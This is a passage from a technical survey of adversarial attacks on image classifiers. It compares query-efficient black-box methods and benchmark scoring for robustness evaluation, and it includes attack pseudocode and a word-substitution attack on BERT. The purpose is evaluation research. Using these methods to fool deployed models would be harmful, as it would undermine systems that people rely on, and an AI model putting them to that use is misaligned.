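Before each binary search, RayS makes a fast check by querying the new direction at the best distance so far. At a distance of 5, the score along (−1, −1) is −30, so the model is wrong and it is worth searching for a nearer boundary. Once the best distance is 5/7, RayS needs only one query to reject (1, −1), because the score there is still 4.3. The routine is:

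```
input: image x, correct class y, direction v of +1s and −1s,
       best distance so far r_best, tolerance t
if the predicted class at x + r_best·v is y:     (fast check)
    return infinity
start ← 0;  end ← r_best
while end − start > t:
    mid ← (start + end) / 2
    if the predicted class at x + mid·v is y:
        start ← mid             (the boundary is further out)
    else:
        end ← mid               (the boundary is nearer)
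return end
```

Chen and Gu's printed pseudocode appears to swap the last two assignments. Followed literally, it would move outward after every error and return 5 for (−1, −1), so RayS would find no improvement. The printed version also limits the first search to an ℓ∞ distance of 1, which the example above leaves out.

The fast check relies on the same assumption as the binary search. If the model is wrong at a short distance and right again at the best distance so far, RayS rejects the direction and misses the nearer error.

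There are 2ᵈ sign combinations for d coordinates, so RayS flips the signs of large blocks of coordinates first, then progressively smaller ones. This saves queries because nearby pixels often need to change in the same direction. Chen and Gu prove that the basic version, which flips one sign at a time, ends at a direction that no single flip can improve, given enough queries. Flipping several signs together may still give a better direction.

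Even the best sign combination may not lead to the nearest boundary point. In the curved example from the previous section, none of the four sign directions ever reaches the boundary, so RayS would find no adversarial example. The nearest one is at δ = (−0.6, −1.025), an ℓ∞ distance of 1.025. Moving the first coordinate past −0.6 raises the score again. The restriction to sign directions probably matters less for images, which have many more coordinates, but a larger query budget can't remove the error it causes.

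SurFree also avoids gradient estimates but searches for small ℓ2 perturbations. Xu and colleagues say it uses geometry to choose which directions to try. In their tests, it found smaller distances than HopSkipJump and SignOPT at 2,000 queries and larger ones at 10,000.

*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) saves queries by comparing two directions at the same distance instead of locating the boundary precisely. If the model is wrong along only one of them, that direction has the nearer boundary. If it is wrong along both, the attack tries a shorter distance, and if it is right along both, a longer one.

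Let a be the probability that the boundary along a direction is nearer than the distance tested. If the two directions are independent, the test separates them with probability 2a(1 − a). This probability peaks at 1/2 when a = 1/2, so the best distance to test is the median of the likely boundary distances. The attack then needs two tests on average, or four queries, while RayS uses about ten queries for a binary search.

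A version of ADBA that estimates this median used 3.4 to 3.9 queries per round on six ImageNet networks, compared with 4.3 to 4.8 for a version that tests the midpoint. These averages don't directly confirm the figure of four, because they include rounds that end after two queries when neither direction beats the current best. The paper's text correctly describes narrowing the range before taking the next midpoint, but the printed pseudocode reverses these steps, so implementations should follow the text.

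ADBA is better suited to finding any error within a fixed epsilon than to estimating distance. Suppose it has recorded a distance just over 5 for (1, −1) and then compares (−1, −1) with (1, 1). It picks (−1, −1) after two queries but still records a distance just over 5, although the boundary in that direction is at 5/7. An evaluator who wants a distance should finish with a binary search along the final direction.

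### Searching with class scores

A score-based estimator can detect whether a step helped even when the predicted class stays the same. The simplest approach estimates the gradient one coordinate at a time, as described earlier. Other score-based attacks try a change and keep it if the scores improve. Square Attack, for example, adds small square patches at random and evaluates them with the same score difference as C&W.

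*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimBA, which picks a random direction from a set of perpendicular ones. It adds a step in that direction if this lowers the probability of the correct class, and otherwise tries subtracting it. This takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update. Because the directions are perpendicular, T steps of length s give an ℓ2 distance of at most s√T. SimBA stops as soon as the model misclassifies the input and doesn't shrink the perturbation afterward, so the final distance depends partly on the chosen step length.

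### The starting point

The January 2026 paper *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* introduced DPAttack, which chooses its first direction without any queries. It splits the image into small blocks, separates each block into frequencies, and measures how much each frequency varies across the blocks. It then generates random noise with the same variation and uses the sign of the resulting change to each pixel as the direction.

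On ResNet-50, this put the starting point much closer to the original image than other methods did.

| Starting direction | Mean ℓ∞ distance | Mean ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| RayS | 0.518 | 147.8 |
| ADBA | 0.354 | 114.9 |
| Image from another class | 0.362 | 55.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.363 | 49.4 |
| DPAttack | 0.078 | 28.9 |

The proposed explanation for this advantage is that networks are most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in ordinary images. The evidence is mixed. For the brightness channel, which affects predictions most, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was 0.81 on one vision transformer but only 0.03 on ResNet-50, the network in the table. The starting direction clearly works on ResNet-50, but it may work for another reason.

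DPAttack then improves the direction by comparing pairs of sign flips, much as ADBA does. RayS and ADBA divide the image into equal blocks, which can separate neighboring pixels that share a sign. DPAttack keeps each run of equal signs together, which reduces about 150,000 coordinates to between 6,000 and 20,000 units.

The next table shows the percentage of 200 images on which each attack fooled ResNet-50 within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.05.

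| Query budget | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0 | 16.5 | 22.5 | 55.0 |
| 100 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 49.5 | 66.0 |
| 500 | 20.5 | 70.5 | 87.5 | 92.0 |
| 1,000 | 20.5 | 89.5 | 93.5 | 97.5 |
| 5,000 | 21.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

DPAttack's lead is largest at 50 queries, when the other attacks have had little time to recover from a distant start. The lead nearly disappears on models trained to resist attack. With 1,000 queries on one such CIFAR-10 network, the success rates were 20.5% for RayS, 20.0% for ADBA and 21.0% for DPAttack, a difference of one or two images. Robustness evaluations often concern such models, so the ResNet-50 results probably overstate how much an evaluator would gain from the better start.

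### Input dimension

Attacks need more queries on images with more coordinates, but they can search a smaller space. Xu and colleagues tested ARS-OPT with random directions drawn from a space of 3 × 56 × 56 = 9,408 dimensions instead of the full 268,203. If the gradient lay entirely in that space, the typical cosine with 200 directions would rise from 0.02 to 0.12. On Inception-v4, the mean ℓ2 distance after 10,000 queries fell from 9.30 to 3.92, a much larger improvement than any from momentum.

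A smaller space can also exclude the perturbations that an attack needs. When SimBA used only low frequencies on ImageNet, its median number of queries fell from 944 to 582. But when the goal was a particular wrong class, the low-frequency version failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while the original succeeded on every image. On CIFAR-10's small images, SimBA averaged 353 queries with the restriction and 322 without it.

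### Help from a substitute model

PARS-OPT, the second attack that Xu and colleagues introduced, adds the gradient of a substitute model to the random directions that ARS-OPT tries. It queries the target model to measure how much this gradient helps, so a poor gradient wastes queries but shouldn't lead to a large step in the wrong direction.

The table gives mean ℓ2 distances over 1,000 images. Distances on the two networks aren't directly comparable, because Swin takes smaller images.

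| Attack | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 queries | Swin, 2,000 queries | Swin, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 11.65 | 45.86 | 10.64 |
| SignOPT | 48.23 | 8.79 | 53.40 | 9.90 |
| SurFree | 38.48 | 13.82 | 34.28 | 13.06 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | 41.91 | 7.21 |
| ARS-OPT, smaller space | 25.02 | 3.92 | 23.04 | 3.99 |
| PARS-OPT, one substitute | 14.02 | 3.82 | 29.26 | 5.01 |
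| PARS-OPT, two substitutes | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.73 | 3.23 |

The choice of substitute model affects the perturbation distance. For Swin, a transformer, a convolutional ResNet-50 substitute helped only moderately at 2,000 queries. Adding ConViT, also a transformer, cut the distance by more than half.

Combining a substitute with the smaller search space can make results worse. With two substitutes on Inception-v4, the distance at 2,000 queries was 9.91 in the full space and 20.52 in the smaller one. Substitutes can also help less as the number of queries grows. In attacks on Inception-v4 that had to produce a particular wrong class, two substitutes reduced the distance from 65.53 to 43.91 at 2,000 queries, but only from 12.69 to 12.32 at 20,000.

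### How query costs fell

The published number of queries per image has fallen from about a million to a few hundred, but the attacks had different goals. All figures below are for ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. Guo and colleagues reported the figures for the attacks that were stopped early, taking the Boundary Attack and OPT results from earlier papers. The last three figures come from the tests of DPAttack, which had a limit of 5,000 queries.

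| Attack | Distance reached | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, run to convergence | ℓ2, median about 0.12 | 1,200,000 |
| Boundary Attack, stopped early | ℓ2, mean 5.98 | 123,407 |
| OPT, stopped early | ℓ2, mean 6.98 | 71,100 |
| Low-frequency Boundary Attack, stopped early | ℓ2, mean 6.34 | 30,000 |
| RayS | ℓ∞, at most 0.05 | 522 |
| ADBA | ℓ∞, at most 0.05 | 249 |
| DPAttack | ℓ∞, at most 0.05 | 180 |

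The drop from 30,000 to 522 queries is partly due to an easier target. Changing each of an image's 150,528 coordinates by 0.05 gives an ℓ2 distance of 19.4, about three times the distance the ℓ2 attacks reached.

A fairer comparison uses only ℓ2 distances and divides them by √d to adjust for image size. The Boundary Attack's distance of 5.98, reached after about 123,000 queries, becomes 0.015. SignOPT reached 0.017 on Inception-v4 after 10,000 queries, and PARS-OPT with two substitutes went from 0.019 at 2,000 queries to 0.009 at 4,000. The number of queries needed to reach roughly the same distance fell from over 100,000 to about 10,000, and then to a few thousand with substitutes. The networks differ, so these are only rough figures.

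Average query counts for the same attack also vary between papers. RayS averaged 574 queries on ResNet-50 in Chen and Gu's tests and 1,244 in those of Wang and colleagues, with the same epsilon and query budget. Wang and colleagues used the latest published weights for the network, which may account for the difference. In their tests, the median-based version of ADBA used 42% to 65% as many queries as RayS, depending on the network.

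A few hundred queries are enough to find an error within a fixed epsilon on an undefended model, but estimating a minimal distance takes more. When Chen and Gu ran RayS on five defended CIFAR-10 networks, the average distance it found to the boundary settled only after around 10,000 iterations.

### Text inputs

Words can't change by small numerical amounts, so attacks on text need another definition of distance. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measure the share of words changed, the similarity in meaning and the fluency of the result. Their decision-based attack first swaps random words for synonyms until the predicted class changes. It then tries other substitutions, using past results and estimates of text quality to choose which ones to query. The query budgets ranged from 50 to 1,000 and covered both steps. With 400 queries per film review, LBA changed an average of 4.2% of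 the words to fool the language model BERT, compared with 14.1% for the best of the other decision-based attacks. But the share of words changed is an upper bound on the true minimum only if the text keeps its original meaning. On a set of shorter reviews, GPT-4o gave the original label to 66% of LBA's altered texts, compared with 91.5% of the unaltered ones, so some of the attacked model's apparent errors may be correct labels for texts whose meaning had changed.

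## Ranking estimators at equal query budgets

An evaluator can directly compare estimators that have the same access to a model by giving each one the same number of queries and seeing which finds smaller distances. The ranking often changes with the query budget, so a comparison needs either a curve over many budgets or a few budgets chosen in advance.

### Distance as a function of queries

Let dᵢ(q) be the smallest distance that an estimator has found for input i after q queries. More queries can lower this distance but never raise it, so its median or capped mean over all inputs falls or stays level as q increases.

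If A's curve lies below B's everywhere, A finds a smaller median distance at every query budget and needs fewer queries to reach any given median. A may still do worse than B on some inputs. For example, if A finds distances of 1, 2 and 9 on three inputs and B finds 3 on all of them, A has the smaller median, but B finds a much smaller distance on the third input.

The query-distortion curves published with FMN run from 1 to 1,000 queries and cover four MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks. On MNIST, FMN generally reached smaller distances with fewer queries than the other attacks, except on one network where BB converged faster in ℓ0 and ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10, FMN matched or beat the others, except that DDN sometimes found smaller ℓ2 perturbations sooner.

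Because the schedules in FMN and DDN depend on the planned run length, these attacks need a separate run for each query budget.

### When the curves cross

In the tests by Xu and colleagues on Inception-v4, SurFree was ahead of SignOPT at 2,000 queries and behind it at 10,000, so no single ranking of the two is correct. An evaluator can instead report one of the following:

- **Distance at fixed query budgets.** This suits someone who knows how many queries they can afford. They should choose the budgets before seeing any results, because anyone who has seen the curves can pick a budget at which their preferred method wins.
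- **Queries needed to reach a given distance.** This suits someone who needs a bound of a certain tightness. If an estimator never reaches the distance, the entry should be "more than" the largest number of queries tried.

*L-AutoDA* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to write decision-based attacks and improved them by evolutionary search. Using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, it compared the best attack, L-AutoDA-20, with the Boundary Attack, HSJA and a variant of HSJA that chooses its step size by grid search. The first table gives median ℓ2 distances.

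| Attack | 2,500 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 1.74 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| HSJA | 2.02 | 1.25 | 0.86 |
| HSJA, grid search | 2.52 | 1.56 | 1.06 |
| L-AutoDA-20 | 1.53 | 0.59 | 0.29 |

L-AutoDA-20 has the smallest median at all three budgets. It also reached HSJA's final median of 0.86 with at most half as many queries, since it was already at 0.59 after 5,000. But the ranking is different for the percentage of images that each attack fooled within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5:

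| Attack | 2,500 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 14.7 | 26.2 | 65.5 |
| HSJA | 9.2 | 16.1 | 24.6 |
| HSJA, grid search | 7.9 | 13.9 | 19.6 |
| L-AutoDA-20 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 80.3 |

By this measure, L-AutoDA-20 is last at 2,500 and 5,000 queries and first at 10,000, because its distances vary little between images. At 2,500 queries, their standard deviation was 0.13, compared with 1.27 for the Boundary Attack. Most images therefore fell below 0.5 at around the same time, between 5,000 and 10,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack had brought the easy images below 0.5 much earlier.

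Both tables come from the same data. Let F(q, ε) be the share of images that an attack has fooled within distance ε after q queries. The success rate is F(q, 0.5), and the median distance is the ε at which F(q, ε) reaches one half. A full robustness curve at each query budget would show both.

The slow start may also result from the evolutionary search, which scored candidates only by their mean distance with a limit of 8,000 queries. Guo and colleagues describe the attack as giving up early efficiency for better results later.

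### The optimality score

At a fixed query budget, each estimator has one robustness curve per model. AttackBench reduces each curve to an optimality score by comparing it with the attack frontier, the smallest distance that any estimator in the pool found for each input.

Let d*ᵢ be the frontier distance for input i, and let e be the largest of these distances. As shown earlier, the area under an estimator's robustness curve up to e is its capped mean distance, (1/N) Σ min(dᵢ, e). An estimator that finds nothing within e leaves the curve flat at the model's ordinary accuracy, ρ(0), so its area is ρ(0)·e. This is the worst possible result, and the frontier's area is the best. The score is the estimator's improvement on the worst result, divided by the frontier's improvement:

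score = (ρ(0)·e − estimator's area) / (ρ(0)·e − frontier's area).

Scionis and colleagues print the formula this way. Cinà and colleagues print the accuracy at e in place of ρ(0), though their text makes clear that they mean accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

Inputs that the model already misclassifies add nothing to either area or to ρ(0), so they drop out. Multiplying the top and bottom by N then gives

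score = Σ max(e − dᵢ, 0) / Σ (e − d*ᵢ),

where both sums run over the correctly classified inputs. Each input therefore contributes the amount by which its distance falls below the cap e.

In the five-input example, the frontier distances are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6, so e is 6.

| Input | Frontier distance | Frontier: 6 − distance | A: 6 − distance | B: 6 − distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
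| 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 (no example found) |
| Total | | 12 | 10 | 11 |

A scores 10/12 = 0.83 and B scores 11/12 = 0.92. The areas give the same scores. The worst possible area is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 and the frontier's area is 2.4. A's score is therefore (4.8 − 2.8)/(4.8 − 2.4) and B's is (4.8 − 2.6)/(4.8 − 2.4).

### Effects of the cap and the pool

B has the higher score although it found no adversarial example for input 5, the hardest one. A found one at a distance of 6, but this added nothing to its score because 6 is the cap. The hardest input never adds to the score, because its frontier distance defines the cap. Inputs with frontier distances just below the cap also count for little, so an estimator can fail on many hard inputs and lose only a small part of its score. An evaluator who cares about hard inputs should read the score together with the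 success rate.

The cap also makes the score depend on which estimators are in the pool. Suppose we add estimator C, which finds a distance of 2.5 on every correctly classified input. The frontier becomes 0, 1, 2, 2.5 and 2.5, and the cap drops to 2.5.

| Estimator | Score without C | Score with C | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 0.75 | 2.8 |
| B | 0.92 | 0.50 | 2.6 (failure counted as 6) |
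| C | – | 0 | 2.0 |

A now ranks above B, although neither found any new distances. C scores 0 despite having the smallest mean distance, because none of its distances are below the new cap. These effects are extreme because there are only five inputs.

With thousands of images, one unusually robust image can set the cap far above the typical distance, which compresses the scores. Suppose the frontier's mean distance over correctly classified inputs is 0.1 and the cap is 1. An attack whose perturbations are always twice as large as the frontier's still scores about (1 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.1) = 0.89. A gap of a few hundredths between two attacks can therefore reflect a large relative difference in distance. Readers need the distances as well as the scores.

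When someone adds an attack to AttackBench, the software recalculates the frontier and all scores from stored results. This keeps the leaderboard consistent, but a score copied from an older version isn't comparable with a new one.

### What AttackBench found

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of white-box attacks from six libraries and from the original authors' code. They used nine models, five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet, and ran every implementation with its default settings and at most 2,000 queries per image. The results cover all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 ImageNet images. An attack's overall score for a given norm and dataset is the average of its scores on that dataset's models.

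The next table gives the three highest overall scores for each norm, using the best implementation of each attack. σ-zero and PDPGD are both minimum-norm attacks. σ-zero is for ℓ0, and PDPGD updates the perturbation and a penalty weight together. Targeted APGD tries several wrong classes and keeps the best result.

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 0.984, FMN 0.853, VFGA 0.802 | σ-zero 0.998, FMN 0.875, VFGA 0.712 |
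| ℓ1 | PDPGD 0.932, APGD 0.909, FMN 0.904 | APGD 0.980, PDPGD 0.973, targeted APGD 0.948 |
| ℓ2 | DDN 0.929, APGD 0.929, targeted APGD 0.922 | DDN 0.986, targeted APGD 0.981, BIM 0.973 |
| ℓ∞ | targeted APGD 0.976, APGD 0.975, BIM 0.946 | targeted APGD 0.992, PDPGD 0.982, FMN 0.982 |

σ-zero's lead in ℓ0 is large on both datasets, but only six implementations competed in that norm. The ImageNet scores in the other norms may be higher partly because the pool was smaller. To save computation, Cinà and colleagues left out implementations that had done poorly on CIFAR-10, so only nine or ten remained in each of these norms, compared with 21 to 42 on CIFAR-10.

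Attacks with the same query limit can also use different numbers of queries. On CIFAR-10, DDN averaged 1,996 queries in ℓ2, while targeted APGD averaged 1,213 in ℓ∞ and VFGA only 406 in ℓ0. VFGA ranked third using about a fifth as many queries as σ-zero, which ranked first.

Several leading attacks, including σ-zero, DDN and FMN, share authors with the benchmark. The 2,000-query limit also suits these attacks, which usually run for 1,000 steps, better than attacks that have to search over epsilon. Neither fact makes the scores wrong, but the ranking might differ at 200 or 20,000 queries.

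The averages hide large differences between models. These are the ℓ2 scores of five attacks on the CIFAR-10 models:

| Attack and version | Undefended | Certified defense | Trained for unseen attacks | Gradient masking | Trained with augmented data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN, Foolbox | 0.980 | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.832 | 0.966 | 0.929 |
| APGD, original | 0.979 | 0.811 | 0.966 | 0.928 | 0.960 | 0.929 |
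| FMN, AdvLib | 0.975 | 0.852 | 0.937 | 0.812 | 0.964 | 0.908 |
| ALMA, AdvLib | 0.989 | 0.828 | 0.625 | 0.376 | 0.984 | 0.760 |
| FAB, AdvLib | 0.969 | 0.861 | 0.974 | 0.012 | 0.956 | 0.754 |

ALMA has the highest score on two of the five models, but its average is low because it does badly on two others. FAB does well on every model except the one with gradient masking, where it scores almost 0. It still fooled that model on 98.2% of the images, so the low score reflects adversarial examples at much greater distances than the frontier. ALMA is a reasonable choice for testing an ordinary undefended network, but DDN or APGD is safer when nothing is known about the defense.

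Some of the published scores for attacks with low success rates can't be right. The TorchAttacks version of APGD made one forward pass and no backward passes, and its success rate on the undefended model was 5.2%, about the model's ordinary error rate. Under the formula, an attack scores 0 if it fools the model on no correctly classified image. But Cinà and colleagues list scores of 0.56 to 0.71 for this version in ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The software may have handled failed runs differently from the formula. The discrepancy casts doubt on VFGA's ImageNet score, since VFGA succeeded on only 63.6% of those images, but not on the scores of attacks that succeeded almost every time.

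### Black-box attacks as the query limit changes

Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) compared 29 query-based black-box attacks in *BlackboxBench*. They rebuilt the attacks on shared code so that the methods would differ only in their core steps. To study the effect of the query limit, they ran ℓ∞ attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50.

Decision-based attacks were compared by plotting the mean squared change per coordinate against the number of queries. CISA, which also uses a substitute model, had the steepest drop at the start. RayS and SFA, another random-search method, also reached small values quickly. Three attacks built on HSJA (QEBA, NonLinear-BA and PSBA) did well and improved at similar rates. OPT and SignOPT still had large perturbations after many queries.

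Measuring perturbations by mean squared change may have put RayS at a disadvantage. RayS changes every coordinate by the same amount, so its mean squared change is the largest possible for its ℓ∞ distance. Another attack can have a smaller mean squared change than RayS but a larger ℓ∞ distance, even though the comparison was among ℓ∞ attacks.

Score-based attacks were compared by their success rate within a fixed perturbation size. MCG, PRGF, BASES and CG-Attack reached high success rates with the fewest queries, but all four use substitute models, which give them information the other attacks lack. The comparison is therefore unequal even when every attack makes the same number of queries to the target. Among attacks without a substitute, Square Attack was the fastest random-search method and SignHunter was the fastest method that estimates gradients. Almost every attack eventually reached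 a high success rate, so a comparison at a large query limit would have shown little difference between them.

The choice of perturbation size has a similar effect. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, no score-based attack succeeded on more than 31% of images at 1/255, and every attack except NES reached 100% at 32/255. The sizes in between were therefore more useful for comparing the attacks' strength.

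### Comparing estimators input by input

A difference between two estimators may depend on which images the evaluator chose. Zheng and colleagues tested this with five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, each containing one image per class. The attacks' average results changed little between sets, and their ranking stayed the same. But results for individual images varied widely, and some images were hard for every attack.

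Because the estimators mostly find the same inputs difficult, an evaluator should run them all on the same inputs and compare them one input at a time. In the five-input example, with B's failure counted as 6, A's distance minus B's is 0, −1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean difference is 0.2 in B's favor. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √5, or 0.37. This estimates how much the mean would vary between samples of five inputs.

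If A and B had each attacked a separate sample, with the same spread of distances, the standard error would be 1.45. Most of that variation comes from differences between easy and hard inputs, which cancel out when we subtract one estimator's distance from the other's on the same input. With 1,000 inputs and the same spread, the standard error would be 0.026 for paired inputs and 0.10 for separate samples. A difference of 0.2 would be about eight standard errors with pairing and two without.

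For medians and other summaries with no simple standard error, an evaluator can use the bootstrap:

1. Draw N inputs at random from the N tested, allowing repeats. Keep both estimators' distances for each input drawn.
2. Calculate the difference between the two summaries on this new sample.
3. Repeat several thousand times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

The example has only 5⁵ = 3,125 possible draws, so we can calculate the result for the mean exactly. B has the smaller capped mean in 62% of them, A does in 19%, and they tie in 19%. The 95% interval for A's mean minus B's runs from −0.4 to 0.8, which includes zero, so five inputs aren't enough to decide which estimator has the smaller capped mean.

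The bootstrap works badly for the optimality score if the cap is recomputed for each new sample. In a large dataset, the hardest input is missing from about 37% of bootstrap samples, and the cap drops whenever that happens. Holding the cap at its original value avoids this.

### Random seeds and the choice of models

Many attacks start from a random point or test random directions, so two runs on the same image can give different distances. Resampling the inputs doesn't measure this variation, so an evaluator should repeat the whole test with several seeds, calculate the summary separately for each, and report the spread.

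Repeating an attack with different seeds to measure how much its results vary is different from using those seeds as restarts. Scionis and colleagues use five extra seeds for random restarts and keep the smallest distance found, which makes the estimator stronger but doesn't show how much a single run varies. Someone who runs a 1,000-query attack with five seeds and reports only the best distance for each image has tested a 5,000-query attack.

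The ranking can depend heavily on which models are tested. DDN and APGD have the same average ℓ2 score on CIFAR-10, but DDN's score is 0.076 higher on the model with the certified defense and 0.096 lower on the one with gradient masking. Replacing a single model could put either attack clearly ahead. DDN's average lead over FMN is only 0.021, but it is ahead on all five models, so that result is less likely to depend on the selection. Testing more images would reduce the uncertainty about each score, but not about how the attacks would do on other models.

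### Default or tuned settings

Cinà and colleagues ran the attacks with default settings to avoid misconfiguring other people's methods. Anyone can repeat such a test, and no one can favor an attack by tuning it more carefully than the rest. The results also apply directly to people who use a library with its default settings.

The argument for tuning is that defaults may suit a different query budget, norm or model. A bad default, such as the five restarts in ART's version of APGD, can make a good algorithm look weak. Even AttackBench had to change the default number of steps for C&W, because the default would have used up the query budget on a single penalty weight. Scionis and colleagues also kept to the defaults, except that they replaced a step in the ℓ0 version of PDPGD to make its perturbations sparser. With its default settings, that version had scored only 0.393 on CIFAR-10 in AttackBench.

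Default settings are therefore right for ranking released programs, but claiming that one algorithm is better than another requires tuning both. For the tuning to be fair, each attack should get the same number of trial settings, run at the final test's query budget on images that aren't in that test. Reporting the default result next to the tuned one would show how much the tuning contributed.

Tuning also uses queries that the final count usually leaves out. Guo and colleagues evolved L-AutoDA-20 over 20 generations of ten candidates, testing each candidate on eight images with up to 8,000 queries per image. The search could therefore use as many as 12.8 million queries, more than the 10 million needed to run the finished attack on 1,000 images with 10,000 queries each. The attacks it beat had fixed settings, and both the search and the test used a ResNet-18 network for CIFAR-10, so part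 of its lead may come from being fitted to that network. If an evaluator repeated the search for every new model, the attack's query count should include those queries. If they reused the finished attack on many models, the search would add few queries per model, but they would first have to check that the attack still beats the others on those models.

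## Comparing white-box with black-box estimators

Giving two estimators the same number of queries is fair when each query returns the same kind of information. White-box and decision-based attacks get very different information from each query, so equal query budgets don't show which one searches better. The right alternative depends on whether the evaluator wants to know how robust a model is or how many queries an attack needs.

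### What one query returns

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 coordinates. A white-box attack gets the slope along every coordinate from one backward pass. A score-based attack needs 150,529 forward passes to estimate the same gradient one coordinate at a time. A decision-based attack gets only a label from each forward pass, which for a network with 1,000 classes carries at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits. If the attack can aim for any wrong class, it uses only one bit, which is whether the label is right.

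Most label queries provide less than one bit of information. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) points out that labels flip only near the decision boundary. A query with a 50% chance of flipping the label, as in a well-placed binary search, provides one bit on average, while a query with a 1% chance provides 0.08 bits.

We can translate this into distance if the boundary is flat. One gradient then gives the exact direction to the nearest point on the boundary. A decision-based attack has to estimate that direction, and the formula of Xu and colleagues in the section on black-box search gives the typical cosine between the estimate and the true direction. The distance to the boundary along the estimate is the shortest distance divided by that cosine.

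| Labels used for the estimate | Typical cosine | Distance found, relative to the true distance |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.03 | 34 |
| 5,000 | 0.15 | 6.9 |
| 150,528 | 0.80 | 1.25 |

The last row uses one label for every perpendicular direction, and the result is still 25% too large.

However, black-box attacks rarely need the whole gradient, so one gradient is not equivalent to 150,529 forward passes. DPAttack, for example, fooled a ResNet-50 within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.05 after 180 queries on average. A gradient also describes only one point, so it may help little if the boundary curves, and it doesn't help at all if it is zero.

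### The price of a backward pass

A less ambitious approach is to measure queries by the computation they require. During training, a backward pass calculates how the loss depends on each layer's input and on its weights. Together these calculations take about as much computation as two forward passes, which is the ratio Ehghaghi and colleagues use for language models. An attack needs only the input calculation, so its backward pass takes about as much computation as one forward pass if the software skips the weight calculation. Scionis and colleagues add forward and backward passes together, weighting them equally.

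The choice can change a ranking. Suppose a white-box attack reaches a certain distance after 400 steps, each with one forward and one backward pass, and a black-box attack reaches the same distance after 1,000 forward passes.

| Price of a backward pass, in forward passes | White-box total | Black-box total | Cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1,000 | White-box |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Tie |
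| 2 | 1,200 | 1,000 | Black-box |
| 150,529 | about 60 million | 1,000 | Black-box |

Counting each backward pass as two queries instead of one increases the total by half for an attack that makes equal numbers of forward and backward passes. This can reverse a ranking only if the black-box attack needs between 1 and 1.5 times as many queries as the white-box attack when each backward pass counts as one. The gap is often far larger, so the choice between one and two usually matters less than the decision to compare by computation at all. Evaluators who report forward and backward passes separately let readers apply their own weighting.

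### Two questions and six rules

The minimal perturbation distance depends on the model, the input and the norm, not on the attacker's access to the model. An evaluator measuring robustness can therefore use every available method and judge the results by distance alone. To measure how many queries an attacker needs, the evaluator must first specify the attacker's access, because a better gradient method doesn't help an attacker who sees only labels.

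Published results often mix these questions. According to *GuidedRay* (2026), white-box research has focused mainly on finding the smallest perturbations, while black-box research has concentrated on efficiency. There are at least six ways to compare the two kinds of result.

| Rule | Best case for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of passes | It is simple and works for attacks that use similar mixes of passes | It treats a label and a gradient as equally informative |
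| Equal computation or running time | It helps an evaluator with a copy of the model decide what to run | A remote attacker can't obtain gradients at any price |
| Separate tables for each level of access | It ranks the options open to a particular attacker | It doesn't compare the groups with each other |
| Run each method until its distance stops falling | No method loses because its query budget was too small | A search can stall far from the nearest boundary |
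| Count the queries a black-box method needs to match a white-box distance | It measures how much hiding the gradient slows an attacker | The target depends on the white-box attack, and the black-box one may never reach it |
| Take the smallest distance from either | It gives the tightest bound on the model's robustness | It ignores cost |

Papers often put white-box and black-box comparisons in separate tables. *GreedyPixel* (2025), for example, compares its attack with gradient-based methods at an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 4/255, and separately with black-box methods limited to 20,000 queries.

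White-box access can't be a disadvantage, because anyone who has the gradients can ignore them and run a black-box attack. If a black-box method finds smaller distances than every white-box method in a table, the comparison left out a good white-box attack.

### RoBIC's two robustness figures

Maho and colleagues used the fourth rule in RoBIC, their benchmark of 16 ImageNet networks. They attacked 1,000 images with a white-box version of boundary projection that sets its own step size, and with SurFree, a black-box attack that uses only predicted labels. In preliminary tests on one network, three white-box attacks reached the same half-distortion (the distance that halves a model's accuracy) when they had enough computation, and boundary projection reached it first. SurFree stopped improving within 3,000 queries, and the benchmark allows it 5,000 as a safety margin.

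These are the results for seven of the networks. Distances are root mean square changes on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

| Network | White-box half-distortion | Black-box half-distortion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEResNeXt50 | 0.12 | 5.01 | 42 |
| ResNet50 (timm library) | 0.15 | 4.35 | 29 |
| ResNet50 (torchvision library) | 0.10 | 2.77 | 28 |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 2.44 | 27 |
| EfficientNet AdvProp | 0.31 | 4.35 | 14 |
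| EfficientNet NoisyStudent | 0.19 | 2.37 | 12 |
| ResNet50, adversarially trained | 2.56 | 9.88 | 3.9 |

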